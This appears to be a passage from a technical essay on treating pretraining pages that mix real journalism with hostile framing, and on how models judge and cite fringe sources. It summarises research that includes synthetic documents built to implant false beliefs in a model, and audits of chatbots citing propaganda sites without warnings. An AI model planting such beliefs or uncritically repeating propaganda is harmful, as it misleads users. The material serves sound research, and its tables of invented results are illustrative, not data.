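Higuchi and colleagues also found that training with tags did not change a model's average loss on untagged text. This fits the calculation for the two sites, where a prompt with no tag leaves the probability of the hostile continuation at 5%. Korbak and colleagues started their tagged models with the good token, so their main toxicity results don't cover prompts with no tag.

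### Marking harmful text

Maini and colleagues used a harmfulness tag in training alongside their rewritten pages. They inserted a special warning token only into segments of text that their scoring software rated unsafe. They placed copies of the token at random positions, with the number of copies equal to 5% of the segment's length. They also tried 3% and 10%, but the model trained at 5% complied with the fewest harmful requests.

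Random placement suits pages that are harmful throughout. If the software treated the burglary article as one segment, it would insert 20 warnings. On average, 12 would fall in the court reporting, two in the joined sentences and only six in the pure framing. The model could learn to associate the warning with reports of trials.

A decoding method called Safe Beam Search uses the warnings to help the model avoid harmful text. It develops several possible continuations at once. At each step, it discards the half of the candidates after which the model is most likely to write the warning token next, then keeps the most probable of the rest. It discards half even when every candidate is harmless. If the model associated the warning with trials, the method would steer it away from accurate court reporting.

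Maini and colleagues tested whether a developer could add the tag after pretraining. They compared a model that had seen the tag in pretraining with one that had seen it only during training to follow instructions. After a little further training on school mathematics, the first model complied with about 8% of harmful requests and the second with about 30%. The team concluded that tags added late are fragile.

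The comparison probably overstates how much timing matters. The 8% matches the result for the whole package, while the other model had gone through standard pretraining. Part of the gap may therefore come from the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which lowered the rate to 20.0% without the tag.

The team had to include the tag in some of the instruction-following training examples, even for the model that had seen it in pretraining, so that the model would continue to interpret it correctly.

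On a mixed page, a pair of tokens around each hostile span would be more precise than scattered warnings. The model would learn that hostile text follows the opening token, and the developer could prevent the finished model from writing that token. If the same labels were used, this should make hostile generalisations about as rare as deleting the spans would, but the model would also have seen the hostile text and learned that it was hostile. The user would not have to supply a tag, as they would with site tags.

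### Whether a tag changes what a model believes

A model can avoid a source's style and still absorb its claims. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn more from text with a tag that has proved reliable. They further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about famous people, replacing each name with a meaningless alias.

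In the first stage, the model read definitions that linked an alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as tags, and the model was not told what they meant. The model also read questions and answers about the aliases. The answers fitted the person named in the definition if it began with the first tag, but not if it began with the second. For example, if a definition with the second tag linked an alias to Socrates, the answers about that alias did not fit Socrates.

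In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers to confirm them. When later asked about these aliases, it answered more accurately if the definition had the reliable tag, so it had learned more from text that looked trustworthy. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

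In one test, however, new definitions with a tag the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. The effect also depended on word order and vanished when the model processed nearly all the training data in a single step, though the model then learned less overall. The researchers used only artificial data and could not fully explain the effect.

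The team then made the tags imperfect, as a site tag on mixed pages would be. When each tag introduced as many false definitions as true ones, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fit the other evidence. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them too much, absorbing false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one.

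Telling a model directly that a text is false may have little effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, each beginning with a neutral tag. The tag and the ordinary pages helped keep the model from mentioning the claim in unrelated answers. But the model still used most such claims when they were relevant, and defended them in debates.

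When Slocum and colleagues added disclaimers that the documents were false, belief fell only for egregious claims, such as a wrong law of gravity. The burglary article's complaint about the press is false but doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so a warning at the top of the page might not stop a model from believing it. But 40,000 documents that all support one claim are much more persuasive than one article.

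### One tag for the facts and the framing

A site tag applies to the prison terms as well as the hostile generalisation. If the site's claims usually conflict with the rest of the collection, a model may learn to discount everything on the site. The prison terms are especially at risk because they may appear nowhere else, so the model would have only the tag to indicate whether they are true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues created this situation in their second stage, where the model learned less from true definitions with the unreliable tag.

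The opposite could happen to a fringe site that copies most of its text from news agencies. Its statements would usually agree with the rest of the collection, so the model might learn to treat its tag as a sign of reliability and learn its conspiracy claims too. A curator can't prevent this by choosing a neutral tag, since the tags in that experiment were random strings and the model learned about them from the text.

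None of these experiments shows whether a model trained on site tags would recall the facts on mixed pages or reject them along with the framing. Gao and colleagues showed that 4chan's address makes a model answer general questions slightly worse, but they didn't check what the model had learned from 4chan's pages. Korbak and colleagues tagged hostile sentences separately from the text around them, but they didn't measure whether the model recalled facts from the same documents.

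Tagging passages instead of sites would avoid much of the difficulty. A curator could put the news agency's name before the 240 tokens of copied court reporting and mark only the hostile spans as harmful. No warning would then cover the prison terms, as in the last row of the table of tagged pages. This requires accurate passage labels, and the model might handle several kinds of tag poorly. When Fan and colleagues put both an address and a quality score before each page, the average was 46.1%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training.

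## How models treat fringe sources that cite real journalism

After training, a model can still see mixed pages when a user pastes one into a conversation or a search tool retrieves one. Researchers have measured how models rate a site's reliability when asked, whether they rely on the site or another source when the two disagree, and whether they cite the site in answers based on web searches. A model that does well on one of these measures may not do well on the others.

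In all three cases, a model should accept the court reporting in the hypothetical burglary article, credit the news agency and reject the framing. If the agency's report is behind a paywall, the model can say that the article attributes its facts to the agency. The model should not give the site's next article extra trust, because the site only copied the reporting.

The opposite failure, which could be called borrowed credibility, occurs when a genuine citation leads a model to treat the framing around it, or the whole site, as reliable.

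### Rating a site when asked

Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, or return −1 for unfamiliar sites. They gave the models only each site's address. The models' ratings agreed well with one another (an average rank correlation of 0.79) but only moderately with those of human experts (0.50).

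Only 41% of the sites got a rating from all nine models. The larger models in each family declined to rate sites more often, and every model rated fewer of the unpopular sites. Some ratings were for the wrong organisation. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's web address for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A small fringe site could easily get no rating, or one based on an organisation with a similar name.

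Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each site from their training data, which would explain why models from different companies agree, but they didn't examine any training data. If they are right, a curator could discard a fringe site's own pages and a model could still rate the site almost as well, as long as other people's descriptions of it stayed in the collection.

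Seven of the nine models also favoured left-leaning sites, rating them higher relative to the experts' scores than right-leaning ones. Telling a model that it was a Republican reversed the bias in every case, while telling it that it was an Independent usually brought its ratings closer to the experts'.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) examined what models base such ratings on. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 sites, about half of which NewsGuard rates as reliable. The models flagged between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites, but Llama 4 Maverick also flagged 35% of the reliable ones and GPT-4o mini flagged 32%. Right-leaning outlets were the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

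The team then gave the models only the sites' addresses, without the homepages. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The homepage text evidently added little to what the models had already learned about the sites. A model that learned about a fringe site in training would therefore probably rate it much the same whether or not its articles cite real journalism. The rating would have to depend more on the text if the site were new to the model.

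When Loru and colleagues asked models for the words behind each rating, the models often listed "local news" for reliable sites and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. The words a model lists may not be the ones that produced its rating. If they are, an accurate article could lower a site's rating because it covers a disputed subject.

In another experiment, software agents running on Gemini read each site's homepage and up to two articles, then scored the site on five criteria chosen from a list of six: accuracy, manipulative language, named authors, ownership, diversity of views and quality of writing. None of the six covers where a site gets its facts, so the burglary article could earn points for accuracy as if it were firsthand reporting from the trial.

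### Relying on a source when sources conflict

A rating doesn't show which source a model will follow when two sources disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this on 13 open-weight models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They used invented people, buildings, events and products so the models couldn't already know the answers.

The researchers gave each model two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked it to choose between the two values. They attributed each table to an invented newspaper, government agency, social media user or named person. They built 7,440 such pairs and presented each one in both orders, because models often choose whichever option comes first.

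For a value A, they measured the effect of the sources as

preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives one date of birth a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If attributing that date to a government agency and the other date to a social media user raises the probability to 75%, the model's preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

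Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. All the models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers, a preference that could help a popular fringe site.

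The researchers then asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. Testing 15 pairs of source types on each of the 13 models gave 195 comparisons. In 139, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its preference in the conflict test, but stronger. In 38, or about a fifth, it was in the opposite direction. A curator who only asks a model what it thinks of a site may therefore misjudge how the model will use that site.

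Most models also rarely chose the option that the question couldn't be answered, even though they had no good way to settle it. OLMo-2 7B assigned that option an average probability of 0.2%. When the tables had no sources, Qwen2.5 32B had the highest figure, 59%, but adding sources lowered it to 46%.

The tables contained no hostile language or links to other reports because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the source's name, so the results can't show whether a citation makes a fringe site more persuasive.

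### What repetition does

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating the less trusted claim could reverse the ranking. They paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the conflicting claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the unrepeated case |
| --- | --- |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
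| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points |

When the social media claim appeared in two identical tables, all 13 models favoured it, even if both tables came from the same user. When a single table named two users, the models still preferred the government agency. The models reacted mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people who backed the claim.

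Repetition matters for mixed pages because fringe sites copy one another. Suppose a site miscopies "six years" from a news agency's report as "sixteen years", and three other sites republish its article. A search tool that retrieves all four pages and the agency's report gives the model the wrong figure four times and the right one once. The agency should be the more trusted source, but repetition could outweigh that. If all four sites copied the figure correctly, repetition would support the fact, but the model would also receive four copies of any framing they shared.

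The last row of the table suggests that a search tool could help by grouping copies of an article and showing the model one version with a list of the sites that published it. This would work for verbatim copies but, like deduplication in training, it would miss reworded ones.

Instructing the models to judge the credibility of each source and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original model answered the same prompt without the repetition. They minimised

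loss = 0.2 × D(original on single, new on single) + 0.8 × D(original on single, new on repeated)

where D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. "Single" means the prompt without repetition, and "repeated" means the prompt with it. The first term keeps the new model close to the original on ordinary prompts, while the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

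The researchers trained a model on conflicting claims from newspapers and named people, then tested it on claims from government agencies and social media users. The training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when an agency's claim conflicted with a social media user's. When the agency's claim conflicted with one that had no source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, but the model's normal preference for the agency also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The researchers retrained only this model, and real search results are much less tidy than two matching tables.

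### Fringe citations in Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared 883,858 of its articles, downloaded within three days of the launch, with the matching Wikipedia articles. The Grokipedia articles cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, Infowars 34 times, and the anti-immigration site VDARE 107 times. The Wikipedia articles never cited Stormfront or Infowars and cited VDARE at most once.

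Grokipedia cited sites with very low credibility scores 12,522 times. These citations made up only 0.03% of its total, but that was three times Wikipedia's share. They were concentrated in sensitive articles. Among articles on controversial topics, 6.4% cited at least one of these sites, compared with 1.9% on Wikipedia.

Some of these citations may be reasonable, such as one that documents what Stormfront's members wrote. But Triedman and Mantzarlis give one example that comes close to borrowed credibility. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about the deaths of people connected to Bill and Hillary Clinton, cites Infowars twice. The article mentions the real death of a former aide and describes Infowars's lists of such deaths as "drawing on public records and witness accounts", without warning readers that Infowars is unreliable. This presents the site's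 use of genuine records as a reason to take its suspicions seriously, although records of a death don't show that anyone arranged it.

Grokipedia also contained 1,050 links to people's conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. In one, a user asked Grok to find damaging information about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from the reply ended up in the introduction to Grokipedia's article about him. A reader who follows that citation finds another AI-written answer instead of the original reporting. If a chatbot took a claim from a fringe site, a citation like this would hide where the claim came from.

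The audit covers only the first version of Grokipedia, so later versions may cite different sources.

### Kremlin-linked sites and gaps in good information

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suggested the network was flooding the web with articles to get them into training data and search results.

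Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, with repeated runs in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Three of the 13 questions were about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. The other ten, which were much more specific, produced all 34 citations. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the cause is a data void, a subject on which good sources have published little. A search tool finds the fringe article because hardly anything else matches the question.

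Both explanations can be true, because a propaganda network could exploit a data void by publishing on subjects that reputable outlets ignore. The team acknowledges that people may create such gaps deliberately. It collected a small sample of answers, all on one day, and nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

The invented burglary trial would be a data void if the agency's report were behind a paywall. Citing the fringe article might then be acceptable, but the chatbot would need to warn the user about the source.

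The chatbots rarely gave such warnings. Four of the 34 answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About two-thirds either said that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but the rest treated the site as one side of a disagreement between sources.

### Other audits of chatbots that search

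In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. They wrote some questions as a neutral fact-checker would and others as someone who believed the claim would. The first two columns of figures cover only sites with a known credibility rating.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Sources with low credibility | Answers citing a disinformation site |
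| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per answer and Perplexity cited six, which partly explains why many more of GPT-5's answers included a disinformation site. Low-credibility sources made up 0.4% of GPT-5's citations when it used its slower "thinking" mode and 2.2% when it didn't. GPT-4o cited slightly more low-credibility sources when the user seemed to believe the claim (2.7% against 1.8%), but the margins of error overlap.

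Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a larger 2026 audit of 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. About 15% of the answers cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet, as did 35% of the answers to foreign policy questions. The company scored the answers with its own AI judges, which agreed with its human experts 86% of the time. A state outlet may be a sensible source for its government's position, so not all of these citations are mistakes. But Claude also cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. That fact is easy to find elsewhere, and citing the tabloid for it presents the tabloid as an authority on the subject.

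Two other studies offer evidence on whether chatbots credit the original source. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models with web search linked directly to the original PolitiFact article in 44% to 59% of their answers about claims that PolitiFact had checked. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT cited the news agencies Reuters and AP relatively more often than Google and Bing did. That is encouraging for the burglary article, whose facts come from an agency.

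Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a site appeared only in AI search results or only in Google's or Bing's. The number of outgoing links was the second most useful predictor, after popularity, and sites with more outgoing links were more likely to appear only in AI search. A fringe site that links to many newspapers might therefore gain some visibility there. However, the team didn't check whether the links led to reputable sources. It also didn't add or remove links to see whether the results changed, so some other feature of sites with many outgoing links could be responsible.

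### What these results reveal about training data

Pretraining data doesn't determine everything a chatbot cites. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC stories published the same day. The best answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, including questions about events only hours old. Those events were too recent to be in the pretraining data, so the chatbots must have found the answers by searching. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the choice of sources in this test also reflected legal considerations and how developers had built their search systems.

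| Evidence | What the model had to work with | Does it reveal what the model learned in training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and Menczer's ratings | A site's address | Yes, because the model had nothing else to use |
| Loru and colleagues' ratings | An address, with or without the homepage | Partly, and most clearly with the address alone |
| Schuster and colleagues' conflicts | Invented claims and sources | Yes for general preferences, but not for knowledge of real sites |
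| Audits of chatbots with web search | Pages chosen by a search system | No, because search and training both affect the answer |
| Grokipedia's citations | An undisclosed writing process | No, for the same reason |

Models that favour government agencies may have learned to do so during pretraining or during the later stages that teach them to follow instructions. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the same model before and after those later stages.

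The search audits are still useful to a curator because they show what users receive. But if a chatbot stopped citing Infowars after its developer changed the pretraining data, the data change might not be the reason. The developer could have added Infowars to a search blocklist in the same week.

### A test for borrowed credibility

None of these studies tested a fringe page that accurately cites a reputable report. A tester could test one with four versions of the burglary article, changing one feature of the original at a time and keeping the court reporting the same.

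| Version | Site name | Link to the agency's report | Framing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Fringe site | Yes | Yes |
| New name | Established newspaper | Yes | Yes |
| No citation | Fringe site | No | Yes |
| No framing | Fringe site | Yes | No |

The tester would make the third version by removing the link and every mention of the agency. The tester would make the last version by deleting the hostile generalisation, the press complaint and the hostile phrases in the joined sentences.

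The tester would then show the model one version at a time, with web search turned off, and ask each question in a new conversation so that one answer couldn't influence the next. The questions would cover the prison terms, the ethnic group, the complaint about the press and the site's general reliability. For versions with a link, the tester would also give the model the text of the agency's report, as if the model had followed the link.

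For each statement, the effect of the citation is

P(model accepts it | original) − P(model accepts it | no citation)

These invented results show a model with a problem:

| Statement | No citation | Original | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The court sentenced the brothers to six years | 70% | 92% | +22 points |
| Crime is typical of the ethnic group | 3% | 8% | +5 points |
| News organisations hid the trial | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
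| The site is generally reliable | 12% | 24% | +12 points |

Only the first change is justified, because the agency's report confirms the sentence. The report doesn't support the generalisation, so agreement with it shouldn't change. Agreement with the press complaint should fall, since the report refutes it. One correctly copied article is also weak evidence that the rest of the site is reliable.

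Changing the site's name should barely affect whether the model accepts the prison terms, because the agency's report supports them under either name. If acceptance drops sharply under the fringe site's name, the model is rejecting a sound fact because of where it appeared. Removing the framing shouldn't affect whether the model accepts the prison terms either, though it could reasonably lead the model to rate the site more favorably.

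A model could do well on the first statement by accepting any page that has a link. To test for this, the tester should add a version in which the fringe article reports a sixteen-year sentence while the agency's report still gives six years. A model that checks the citation would detect the difference.

A reliable test would need several hundred invented stories, with the names of ethnic groups swapped between them, so that the model's knowledge of a real case or bias about one group didn't decide the result. The site names should be real, because the model can't have learned the reputation of an invented site.

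Models' stated ratings don't always match their behaviour, so the tester should also check whether the citation changes how much the model relies on the site. The tester could show the model the burglary article, then present conflicting claims from the fringe site and an unfamiliar site about an unrelated subject, such as the date a bridge opened. If the model follows the fringe site more often after the original version than after the version with no citation, the link to the trial report has made the site more persuasive on a subject the report doesn't cover.

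A second round could test citation by putting the pages in a closed collection that the model can search. The tester would leave the agency's report out of half the runs, to imitate a data void, and vary the number of fringe copies from one to five. The tester would count how often the model credits the agency and how often it cites the fringe site without a warning, and check whether extra copies make the model more likely to repeat the fringe framing.

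## Choosing a treatment and testing the result

A curator can choose a treatment for a mixed page by asking four questions in order:

1. Do the pages already kept state the embedded facts?
2. Can software separate the facts from the framing?
3. Does the model need to recognise this kind of framing?
4. What does the budget allow?

The curator first searches other pages for the page's facts, because this can make the remaining steps unnecessary. If other pages state all of those facts often enough, the curator can discard the page and lose little, unless the model needs examples of the page's framing.

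### Searching the collection for a fact

Suppose the fact is that the court sentenced the brothers to six years in prison. The search that needs the least compute looks for verbatim copies of a sentence that states this fact. Infini-gram, a text search engine, keeps a sorted index of every position in a collection, so it can count a phrase without reading the whole text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes such an index for collections of trillions of tokens.

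In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used infini-gram to count occurrences of sentences from novels in two pretraining collections. Each query took about 30 milliseconds. At that speed, running one query for each of ten million facts would take about 83 hours, or less if several ran at once.

Nik Khah's experience suggests some precautions when counting copies of a text. A different quotation mark or line break prevents a match, so the true number of copies may be higher than the count. Searching for a 140-word paragraph typically returns no matches, while sentences of 10 to 16 words are specific enough to identify a source and short enough to survive small changes in formatting. A broken index also returns no matches, so each batch of searches should begin with a sentence known to be in the collection.

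An exact search misses a report that says "the pair got six-year terms". A broader search finds sentences that contain both the subject and the object of the fact, here the brothers' names and the prison term. *Under the Influence* (2026) used this method to remove facts from training data. The broader search can return sentences that mention the names and the term without stating the fact, and it misses reports that spread the fact over two sentences.

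Searching by name can also miss relevant passages, because a report may call someone "the defendant" after the first line. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled entities (people, places and organisations) in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team". Searching by these labels beat searching by name for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the name-search method. As the searches returned more passages, the precision of label searches stayed above 97%, while that of name searches fell as low as 27%.

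Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight H100 processors. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 267,000 processor hours, so a curator should first run a search that needs less compute and label only the passages it returns. The method also relies on Wikidata entries, which two local burglars are unlikely to have.

The last step is to compare meanings. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a two-stage check that removed quiz questions whose facts also appeared in the training questions. Software found up to ten similar training questions for each quiz question, and a language model then judged whether any of them asked for the same fact. Two questions about one person counted as different if they asked for different facts. A curator needs the same rule, because an article that gives the brothers' ages doesn't help a model learn their prison terms.

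### Searching the final collection

The curator should run the search on the final collection, after all filtering and deduplication. *Olmo 3* describes deduplication that cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, so a count from before that step could include many copies that were later removed. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline that removes duplicates before filtering and records how many documents were in each group of duplicates. If a court report had five copies and the only one kept is on a fringe site, a later filter may remove it, but the recorded count will still be five.

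Source rankings can prevent this. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks the pages in a near-identical pair by source priority and page quality, then removes the lower-ranked one. A curator could rank news agencies above sites that copy them.

Page-level counts also miss partial copying. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that repeated text often covers only part of a document. Even though 60% of the burglary article is copied from the agency's report, it may not count as a near-duplicate, so the curator has to search for individual facts.

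### How many mentions a model needs

A model may need to see a fact many times to learn it, so one other mention may not be enough. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo models and inserted passages about fictional people and places. They showed the models some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart.

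Each exposure made the correct words more likely, and the gain then faded. Every tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure removed about the same share of the original gain. Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold, a maximum interval between exposures. If exposures to a fact are further apart than that, the model forgets each gain before the next one and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They extrapolated this threshold and didn't observe it directly.

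Verbatim repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases at first, but those gains usually faded faster. Both ended up at a similar level, so ten copies of one agency report are not clearly better than ten differently worded reports.

Newer experiments give a rough idea of how often a fact must appear in training data for a model to learn it. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed invented biographies into web text and varied how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. Their models had about 40 million parameters and rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at about 10 exposures to 80% at about 100.

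In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted differently worded documents about invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. They trained only one model for each setting.

Larger models probably need fewer exposures. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a seven-billion-parameter model learned more from each exposure than a one-billion-parameter model did. Longer training did not make exposures more effective in those tests, but *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports the opposite for small models that memorised sequences. Late in training, the largest one-layer models could memorise a new sequence after a single exposure. Curators should therefore measure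 how many exposures their model needs instead of adopting 100 as a rule.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model's chance of recalling a fact correctly rises with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, so a sixth mention adds about as much as 100 more mentions of a fact that already has 500. This is only a correlation, but *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which removing documents relevant to a fact from pretraining lowered accuracy on that fact.

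These results suggest that facts fall into three groups. If the kept pages mention a fact hundreds of times, a mixed page adds almost nothing. If they mention it a few times, one more mention could help. If they never mention it, the mixed page is the only source, but a small model would probably not learn the fact from a single mention.

The curator could add several differently worded statements of an important fact in the last group. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that varied examples helped a model use a fact in new situations more than repeated statements did. The curator must check the fact first, because every new statement would repeat any error.

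### Separation, recognition and budget

If the kept pages lack some of the facts, the choice of treatment depends mainly on whether those facts appear in the same sentences as the framing, as the table below shows.

If the model will moderate comments or answer questions about fringe articles, the curator can keep a sample of mixed pages and mask or tag the hostile passages. A small amount of masked text made OLMo better at recognising toxicity, so a small sample may be enough.

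The treatments that are possible depend on the budget. Discarding a page requires only a label for the whole page. Deletion, masking and passage tags require labels within the page, and rewriting requires one language model to generate text and another to check it. On a small budget, simple rules for individual lines may be enough for the clearest cases. In an experiment with 530-million-parameter models, *FLUX* replaced some page-level rules with line-level ones and kept 16.4% more tokens than a standard set of page filters. The average benchmark score also rose from 44.24 to 45.45. However, those rules targeted clutter and swear words, not hostile framing.

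| Situation | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Kept pages state every fact often enough, and the model has enough examples of the framing | Discard the page |
| Kept pages lack some facts, which are in clean sentences | Delete the framing |
| Kept pages lack some facts, which are in joined sentences | Delete the hostile phrases, or rewrite those sentences and check each claim |
| The model needs to recognise the framing | Keep a sample with the hostile passages masked or tagged |
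| The site frames by selecting stories | Limit the number of pages from the site |

### A routing rule based on severity

Arnett and colleagues published a simpler rule for old books and newspapers. Their classifier, Celadon, scores each text from 0 to 3 in five categories, and the total determines what happens to the text. Celadon misses some of the most hostile texts.

| Scores | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
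| Total of 0 to 3, with no category above 2 | Leave the text alone |
| Total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 with zeros elsewhere | Add a content warning |
| Total of 7 or more | Have a language model rewrite the text |

Llama 3.1 writes the warning, which explains why the text may be harmful. It works without Celadon's scores, so the warning can contradict them and state that the text is harmless. Llama 3.1 also does the rewriting, with a prompt to remove the toxicity, stay close to the original style and wording, and list its changes.

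The rule works poorly for mixed pages because it adds up the category scores. Each category has a maximum score of 3, so a text needs points in at least three categories to reach 7. A text that urges violence against one ethnic group could score 3 for violence and 3 for race and origin, a total of 6, and get only a warning. A text with scores of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 would go to the rewriter even though it isn't severe in any category.

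The burglary article would probably score 3 for race and origin and 0 or 1 for violence, so it would get a warning. That would preserve the prison terms, but the model would train on all the framing. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, warnings did little to stop a model from treating false claims as true.

Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds because out-of-copyright text is scarce and they wanted to preserve its historical character. They trained the classifier but did not train a language model on the treated text, so they did not test whether the rule reduces a model's bias or preserves its knowledge.

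### A million mixed pages

A hypothetical case shows how much the search for duplicates can save. A curator has a million mixed pages, each with 400 tokens and ten embedded facts, or ten million mentions in total. The kept pages cover 95% of these mentions well enough. Each remaining mention is of a different fact that appears on one mixed page and nowhere else, so discarding all the mixed pages would lose 500,000 facts.

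A rewriter drops 8% of the facts it handles and alters 1%, so it saves 91% of the 500,000, or 455,000. But if it rewrites every page, it also alters 1% of all ten million mentions, or 100,000. Of these, 95,000 contradict facts that the kept pages already state correctly, so rewriting those mentions gains nothing.

The curator could instead rewrite only pages with at least one unduplicated fact. The number of these pages depends on how the unduplicated facts are distributed. If each of the ten facts on a page has an independent 5% chance of being unduplicated, about 40% of pages (1 − 0.95¹⁰) have at least one. If the unduplicated facts are concentrated on pages where every fact is unduplicated, only 50,000 pages need rewriting.

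| Plan | Pages rewritten | Facts saved | Mentions altered | H100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discard every page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite every page | 1,000,000 | 455,000 | 100,000 | 350 |
| Rewrite pages with unduplicated facts, evenly spread | 401,000 | 455,000 | 40,000 | 140 |
| Rewrite pages with unduplicated facts, concentrated | 50,000 | 455,000 | 5,000 | 18 |

The hours are based on the speed of REWIRE, the rewriting method that uses a 70-billion-parameter model, and exclude searching and checking. All three rewriting plans save the same facts, but the selective ones introduce far fewer errors. On evenly spread pages, the curator could go further and have the model restate only the unduplicated facts, which would cut altered mentions from 40,000 to 5,000.

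Those last 5,000 errors are the most harmful individually, because no other page gives the correct version. The curator should spend the checking budget on them.

The search will make mistakes too. If it misses 10% of the 9.5 million duplicated mentions, the model restates 950,000 mentions unnecessarily and alters 9,500 of them. If it wrongly finds matches for 2% of the unduplicated facts, the curator loses 10,000 facts. The second mistake is harder to reverse because the curator no longer has any text to check, so facts with uncertain matches should count as unduplicated.

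### A fair comparison of treatments

The calculation counts the facts in the text, but only training can show how many of them a model learns. A fair comparison would apply six treatments to the same million pages and train models on the results: discarding, keeping, span deletion, loss masking, rewriting and tagging. Every model would train on the same number of tokens, with ordinary text making up the difference. The table uses a total of 7.2 billion tokens and invented figures for the treated pages.

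| Treatment | Tokens from mixed pages | Tokens of ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discarding | 0 | 7.20 billion |
| Keeping | 400 million | 6.80 billion |
| Span deletion | 240 million | 6.96 billion |
| Loss masking | 400 million, of which 160 million masked | 6.80 billion |
| Rewriting | 280 million | 6.92 billion |
| Tagging | 410 million, including tags | 6.79 billion |

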